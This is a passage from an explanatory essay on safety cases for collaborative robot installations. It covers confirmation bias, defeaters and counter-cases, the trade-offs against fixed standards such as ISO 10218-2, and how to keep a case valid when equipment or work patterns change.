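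Leveson also argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson disputed this in a review of the paper. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so comparing industries can't isolate the effect of safety cases.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that developers only write safety cases at the end, but accept confirmation bias as a credible objection. This bias can also affect conformity with a standard. For example, an integrator who hopes for level d can persuade themselves that the worker could avoid the arm, and so choose P1 in the risk graph.

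### Recording doubts about the case

Many replies to the criticism require developers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a measured stopping time of 0.62 s when the integrator claimed 0.55 s. An undercutting defeater weakens the reason for believing a claim. For example, volunteer studies cast doubt on whether a force on the chest below ISO's 280 N limit is harmless.

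Hawkins's method makes developers look for doubts at every level of the argument, while they can still change the design. It gives them five ways to respond, which could work like this on the bench:

| Doubt | Response |
|---|---|
| The worker might raise the speed cap | Rebut it by showing that the controller locks the setting |
| ISO's limit for the chest may be too high | Change the system by lowering the speed |
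| The force-measuring device may have been inaccurate | Add a confidence argument with its calibration record |
| Temporary workers may miss the training | Add an operational argument with regular audits |
| People may approach faster than 1.6 m/s | Monitor approach speeds with the scanner |

The doubt about the chest limit affects the choice of speed. At 0.24 m/s, the spring model predicts a force of 131 N on a trapped chest. That is less than half of ISO's limit but above the 110 N that Behrens and colleagues proposed for a brief impact on the breastbone. Lowering the speed to 0.20 m/s would reduce the predicted force to 110 N.

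*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, adds the counter-case, a full argument that the system is not safe. It also recommends measuring how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that developers using this approach must defeat each doubt, mitigate it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The case fails if a significant doubt can't be defeated or mitigated.

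Lists of doubts can also create false confidence, for instance if a developer records only doubts that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording how serious each doubt is, the assumptions behind it and, if it was dismissed, why, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

Independent reviewers can find unstated assumptions and may know of accidents elsewhere. The integrator could ask an engineer from another project to write the counter-case for the bench with the person who works at it. But a reviewer whose employer wants the installation finished may share the integrator's bias, so an independent reviewer must also be free to reject the case.

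These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence of how much they reduce bias. Hawkins illustrates his method with an invented safety case for an insulin pump, where searching for doubts reveals that allergic reactions are missing from the hazards. He leaves validation of the method to future work. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

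### Safety cases and fixed standards

Following a standard has advantages for an ordinary installation. Two integrators who apply Annex L with the same inputs will calculate the same separation distance, and an inspector can check it quickly. The committee that wrote the standard has already considered typical hazards, and in the EU a listed standard brings a presumption of conformity. Small firms don't have to write their own safety argument or find someone qualified to judge it.

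A standard helps much less with a machine its committee didn't foresee. Adler and Feth, from the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the sensor maker SICK, write in ERCIM News that industrial automation commonly relies on dedicated protective devices that evaluate data in a fixed way. They propose machines that evaluate machine-readable assurance cases themselves, and they see a conflict between this proposal and the traditional standards.

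A safety case can cover new machines and unusual conditions, and the developer must state assumptions that a certificate may leave out. But it takes more work, and its quality depends heavily on who writes and reviews it. It also can't replace missing evidence: the maker of a kitchen robot could write an excellent safety case and still have no reliable force limit for a child's chest.

The best safety case for the bench combines conformity with ISO 10218-2, which supports the subclaims on distance, contact and sensing, with a page or two of argument about how people use the bench. A walking humanoid has no dedicated standard yet, so its maker needs a much fuller case.

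### Keeping the case valid

When something changes, the integrator has to find the claims and evidence it affects, then everything that depends on them. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, propose partly automating this search. They attach tags to the argument and turn each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula, so software can highlight evidence that a change invalidates. Their example is a factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking.

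If the payload of the arm on the bench changes from 2 kg to 3 kg, a search for "payload" would find the stopping and contact tests. But if the arm starts to carry a much longer part that still weighs 2 kg, the same search would miss the separation distance, which has to change. A search can find it only if someone thought to tag the part's length as well.

None of the subclaims relies on the planner, but the integrator should check after a planner update whether the new version triggers more protective stops. Frequent hard stops can wear the brakes faster than the maintenance plan allows for. An attacker could also change the software. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) describes guidance to set up a security perimeter and do the safety analysis inside it. The safety case then has to include the assumption that the perimeter is secure.

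Changes in how people work are easier to miss than changes in equipment, which someone has to install. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the surroundings of such systems change throughout their lives, and that monitoring is needed to recognise when this happens. The bench's scanner could record how fast people approach. If the records showed some people approaching at 2.0 m/s after a change of shift pattern, they would contradict the assumption behind the 1.48 m separation distance.

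Hawkins recommends restricting or halting operation if necessary while engineers assess such a finding. At the measured braking rate, lowering the arm's top speed from 0.89 to 0.74 m/s would make the same distance sufficient for a person approaching at 2.0 m/s. The integrator could make that change the same day, then find out why people have started walking faster.
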